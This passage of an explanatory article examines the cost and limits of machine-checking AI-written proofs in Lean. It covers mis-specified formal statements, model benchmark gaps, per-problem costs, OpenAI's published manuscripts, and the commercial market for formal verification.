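Lean turns these commands into a detailed logical argument and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts the argument only if every step follows the rules. Users have to trust the kernel, but not omega or the AI model that wrote the proof. If the last line gave k + m + 1 instead, Lean would reject it. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so anyone who scores AI-written proofs has to reject files that contain it.

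A proof can be easy for the kernel to check but hard for a person to read. In *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the start-up Axiom says its mathematicians struggled to follow one of its system's geometric proofs until they drew the diagram themselves. But anyone with Lean can recheck that proof and 11 others by running one command, given in Axiom's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

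The kernel compares the proof with the formal statement, which may not match what the customer meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero, and a model supplies this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts it. But "Nat" means the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean returns 0 when a subtraction would go below zero. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the example 1 − 2 = 0. A customer with €50 who withdraws €80 therefore has a balance of €0 in the theorem and −€30 in reality. The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out overdrafts. With "Int", which includes negative numbers, the statement would be false unless the bank added a condition that the withdrawal can't exceed the balance.

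Missing or contradictory conditions cause similar trouble. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an exam question about finding the nearest point in a set. The original question omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point, so the formal version adds it. The opposite mistake is to assume things that can't all be true, which makes any conclusion provable. To catch such errors, three experts independently translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

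People therefore still have to do some checking, but much less. A reader has to understand a statement of a few lines, and the kernel can check the proof, which may run to several thousand lines.

Who writes the formal statement also matters. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published Lean versions of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and argued that AI companies should all use the same version so that people could compare their results. Five of the six problems required contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, so a company that put the answer into its own formal statement would have given its system an easier problem.

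### How many answers a model loses in Lean

Pu and colleagues tested models on 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral exams. Each model had one attempt at each problem in words and 32 in Lean. The figures are problems solved out of 100.

| Model | Undergraduate, in words | Undergraduate, in Lean | Doctoral, in words | Doctoral, in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
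| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

These gaps are far larger than the 20 points in the arithmetic experiment, but they probably overstate the problem. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded the proofs written in words and may have passed some bad ones. The models also had to write their Lean code without seeing any error messages, and a human programmer would do badly that way too. The models often cited theorems that don't exist in Lean's library.

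Error messages help a lot. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems. It solved 20.0% of the easier half with 128 separate attempts at each problem, and 36.6% with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections. Their full system, LEAP, also breaks a theorem into smaller ones and stores those it has proved for reuse. It solved 83.3% of the easier half and 56.7% of the harder half.

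Human experts had graded an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 55.2% and 17.6% on the same two halves when it wrote its proofs in words. LEAP scored higher in Lean, but it used a newer model and far more computing, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean has become the easier format. On its own, the newer model scored only 20.0% and 3.3% in Lean. Giving it a correct proof in words to translate left both figures unchanged, so the hard part for that model was writing valid Lean.

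*MathCoPilot* (2026) found more benefit from having models write an ordinary proof before the Lean version, which raised their successes from 10 to 20 of 63 cases. Even then, they failed completely in some fields, often because Lean's library lacked the necessary background. Geometry is also difficult. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem but only two of the 14 geometry problems, and *MechMath* (2026) left the geometry problem out of its IMO 2025 test because it is hard to state in Lean.

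The gap has shrunk very quickly on contest mathematics outside geometry. PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the benchmark's Lean leaderboard from January 2026, on which an early-2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three problems and a newer system, Aleph Prover, solved 668. The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, since Gemini had one attempt at each problem and Aleph could spend up to $1,400. Still, Aleph's score leaves almost no room for a gap in accuracy on these problems.

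Results from the 2025 IMO suggest the same thing. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in words, and Kung and colleagues report that Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the start-up Harmonic, also reached the gold-medal standard. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that two Chinese companies' models earned full marks from the official graders a year later. Contests are now too easy to reveal much difference between proofs in words and machine-checked proofs. The results in analysis and geometry suggest that the gap is closing more slowly where Lean's library is thin.

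### The extra time and money

Three systems have solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean. Kung and colleagues compare the systems' reported running times, summed over the problems.

| System | All 12 problems | Hardest problem (A5) | Tokens for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 3,889 minutes | 2,040 minutes | not reported |
| AxiomProver | 2,682 minutes | 518 minutes | 105 million |
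| LEAP | 822 minutes | 122 minutes | about 28 million |

Problem A5 is to find which patterns of rises and falls occur in the largest number of orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians and its system found the same idea, which a person can sketch in a couple of paragraphs. The Lean proof took 2,054 lines because it had to spell out every special case. Axiom calls this "the tax you pay" for a machine-checked proof.

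The tax appears to be falling, since LEAP, the newest of the three systems, took less than a third as long as AxiomProver. But the systems used different models and hardware, so LEAP's better method may explain only part of the speedup. On A5, LEAP used slightly more tokens than AxiomProver.

A formal proof of a contest problem costs about as much as an hour of a lawyer's time or less, except for the hardest problems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) gives a budget of about $50 for most of the Putnam problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for A5. Aleph Prover solved 637 PutnamBench problems at an average of $54 with a limit of $400, and 668 at an average of $68 with a limit of $1,400. If those averages cover all 672 problems, the 31 additional solutions cost about $300 each. *Beyond the Library* (2026) gives a cost for its own system of about $29 per problem at list prices, or less than $5 on a flat-rate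 subscription.

None of these projects reports what it would have cost to reach the same success rate using the same system with proofs written in words, so we can't express the tax as a percentage in the way Leike proposed.

### OpenAI's manuscripts: solving first, formalising later

A developer can avoid losing accuracy by letting the model solve the problem in words and then translating the proof into Lean. This is Kim and Lee's arrangement, with Lean's kernel as the verifier. If the translation fails, the customer still has the original answer but must check it some other way.

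OpenAI worked in this order on the ten research results it announced in the summer of 2026. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each argument. OpenAI doesn't give the cost of writing the Lean proofs, which would be the most useful number for estimating the tax on research mathematics.

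The company released a much larger collection on 6 October 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model produced them from about 4,000 problems. An average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Many results have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of those without them could contain errors.

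Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Reports don't give the number of faulty manuscripts that had one, so it's unclear how many errors formalisation would have prevented.

For the other 58%, mathematicians have to read the proofs, which can take years. Kung and colleagues give the example of the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, its referees said they were only 99% certain it was correct, and a formal proof then took about a decade. If models can do such work in days, a formal proof could easily cost less than a thorough expert review.

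Lean can't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit, so experts still have to judge both. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's earlier ten results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Mathematicians want formal proofs. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has asked AI laboratories to supply them whenever possible, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). But OpenAI gave its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts away, so no payment accompanied this demand.

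### Who pays for verification

Investors have put large sums into startups working on machine-checked proofs. Axiom raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion in a $120 million round that the chipmaker Nvidia joined in January, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

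There is much less evidence of sales. Sacra's *Axiom Math*, a profile for investors, describes Axiom as having no revenue and lists quantitative finance as a market the company hopes to enter. The profile may be out of date, because the total funding it lists is less than Axiom raised in its March round alone. Harmonic doesn't appear to have published any revenue figures. Journals have accepted some of Axiom's proofs, which helps its reputation but isn't evidence of sales.

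Axiom's larger ambition is to verify code written by AI. That market is much bigger than the one for mathematics, but customers would have to specify what each program should do. For example, if the only requirement for a program that sorts names is that its output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The customer must also require that the output contain every name from the original list.

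Amazon already sells a related product to businesses. Its Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, turn a company's written policy into logical rules and test a chatbot's answers against them. The customer reviews the rules before using them. Amazon advertises up to 99% verification accuracy, a figure that accounts for the risk of mistranslating an answer into logic. The consultancy PwC has publicly adopted the product, but it also builds services on it for clients, so it is a business partner as well as a user. Amazon doesn't report the product's revenue separately.

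The checks work on the text a model produces and don't change the model, so a customer can still use the most accurate one available. The customer pays for the extra computing and accepts some delay.

Companies in older markets pay for verification when errors are expensive enough. In 1994 a fault in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Intel later used formal proof on its arithmetic circuits, and chip designers now buy verification tools from suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys. In aviation, certification standards allow manufacturers to replace some software testing with formal methods, and Airbus has used the commercial tool Astrée to rule out certain kinds of failure in flight-control software. Google and Mozilla have put verified cryptographic code into their browsers, although much of that code came from publicly funded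 research and is free to use.

These buyers can spread the cost of a proof over many copies of one design. A proof that costs $1 million adds 10 cents to each of 10 million chips. But a customer who asks an AI model a question that nobody else will ask has to pay for the whole proof. The older buyers also mostly paid to verify designs made by human engineers, so they didn't have to choose between a more accurate AI model and one whose answers a computer could check.

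### Questions that have no formal statement

Lean can't check the answers to most professional questions, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. A tenant may ask whether a worn carpet counts as ordinary wear and tear. A program could prove that a dose is below the maximum for a patient's weight, but not that the doctor has made the right diagnosis. Whether a city should build a tram line depends on forecasts and on how much the city values shorter journeys against lower taxes. A formal proof could start from assumptions about these things, but people would then argue about the assumptions.

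Even mathematics has this problem to a lesser degree. Problems for Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems are meant to be mostly expressible with existing library definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup. Law and medicine have no comparable library of agreed definitions.

Parts of professional work are precise enough, however. Suppose a city offers a heating grant to people who earn less than €20,000 a year and have lived there for at least 12 months. A chatbot tells Maria, who earns €18,500 and moved to the city 14 months ago, that she qualifies. The rule is

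income < 20,000 and months of residence ≥ 12,

so a program can confirm the answer instantly. It would also catch a chatbot that told her she needed two years of residence. But if Maria spent five of those months abroad caring for her mother, an official has to decide whether she was still living in the city. The program can only work with the number the official enters.

Tax and benefit rules contain many calculations of this kind. Researchers in France developed Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code. While using it, they found a bug in the official software for family benefits. Lawyers work with the programmers to check that the code matches the text of the law.

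Translating the grant rule and having a lawyer approve it is expensive, but an agency can reuse the result for every applicant until the law changes. If this work cost €50,000, it would add 50 cents per decision over 100,000 applications and €500 over 100. High-volume decisions by tax offices, benefit agencies and insurers are therefore better prospects for formal checking than a lawyer's advice on a single dispute.
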